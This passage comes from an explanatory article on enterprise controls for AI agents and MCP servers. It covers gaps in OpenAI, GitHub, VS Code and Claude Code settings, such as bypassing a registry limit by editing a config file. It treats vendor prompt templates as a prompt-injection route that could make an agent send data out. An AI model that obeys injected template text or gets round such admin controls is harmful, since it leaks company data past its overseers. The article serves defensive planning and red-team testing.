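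These controls have gaps that an administrator could easily miss. OpenAI (2026) introduced plugin access by role on 8 October, but once a skills-only plugin is on for the workspace, members can use it even when their role shows it as disabled. GitHub's older method limits staff to servers in a private registry, but it matches only names or identifiers, and users can bypass it by editing a configuration file, as GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* acknowledges. GitHub also notes that this restriction doesn't apply to Copilot's cloud agent.

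The same computer may run several agents, and one agent's rules don't apply to another. Microsoft says the Claude and Codex agents inside VS Code can't enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code turns these agents off by default wherever a company uses those settings. An administrator can turn the agents back on, but they then run without Copilot's controls on permissions, servers and plugins. Claude Code's fixed list of servers doesn't cover connectors from Anthropic's desktop app, so administrators have to manage those connectors elsewhere.

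All these settings apply to servers, plugins, skills, apps or actions. None lets an administrator approve one MCP prompt and block another from the same server, or give a prompt its own permissions. A company could come close by putting reviewed templates on an internal MCP server, but staff would still need the vendor's server for its tools, and the vendor's prompts would appear in the menu beside the reviewed ones. Errico and colleagues recommend a gateway, a single checkpoint through which all MCP traffic passes. A gateway could remove the vendor's prompts from the menu while keeping the vendor's tools available.

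To follow the third policy, a company can build a separate agent for outside prompts. In ChatGPT, the person who builds a "workspace agent" decides which actions it may take. A sales agent that can read records but can't send mail or take any other outgoing action would be safe from the audit line, whatever the vendor's template contained.

### What "until" should mean

A restriction that lasts "until such models exist" has no clear end, because CaMeL and FIDES are already published designs. The four conditions below are the author's own proposal for when a company could let a vendor's templates run with access to sensitive tools. A company can test each condition on the product it uses.

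1. **The text stays fixed.** The application runs only the approved version of a template. To test this, change one word on a test server and check that the application refuses the new text until somebody approves it.
2. **Each template has its own permissions.** An administrator can deny a template the mail tool while the salesperson keeps it for her own requests. To test this, turn off all filters, run the template with the audit line, and check that the application refuses the email and records the attempt.
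3. **Outsiders have attacked the system through templates.** A team that knows the design has written hostile templates for it, revised them after each failure and published the results. Tests that hide attacks only in emails and web pages don't count.
4. **Ordinary work still gets done.** The company decides beforehand how many failed tasks it will accept. If the protection causes more than that, staff will ask for exceptions until little protection is left.

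The third condition means little without many attempts. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand failures would put it below roughly 0.1%. At two hundred summaries a day, a vendor that attacked every time with a 0.1% success rate would still succeed about once every five days.

For this reason, the company should not accept a low attack success rate with a filter as a substitute for the second condition. Engineers can fix a gap in a permission rule and rerun the test, but they can't list every wording that a filter would miss.

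The company can lift the restriction one template at a time, without always waiting for all four conditions. A template that only reads a record and writes on the salesperson's screen can run now if the agent has no way to send data out. One that sends follow-up emails should wait. Somebody should read both templates, since none of the four conditions would reveal one that plays down complaints about the vendor's product.

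A company should repeat the first two tests after every update of the application, and restore the restriction if either fails, because an update can change what a setting does. Before version 2.1.259 of Claude Code, for example, administrators could use the approved list to keep some servers in their own fixed set from loading. Since that version, most such servers load anyway, without notice, unless the administrator has also put them on the blocked list.
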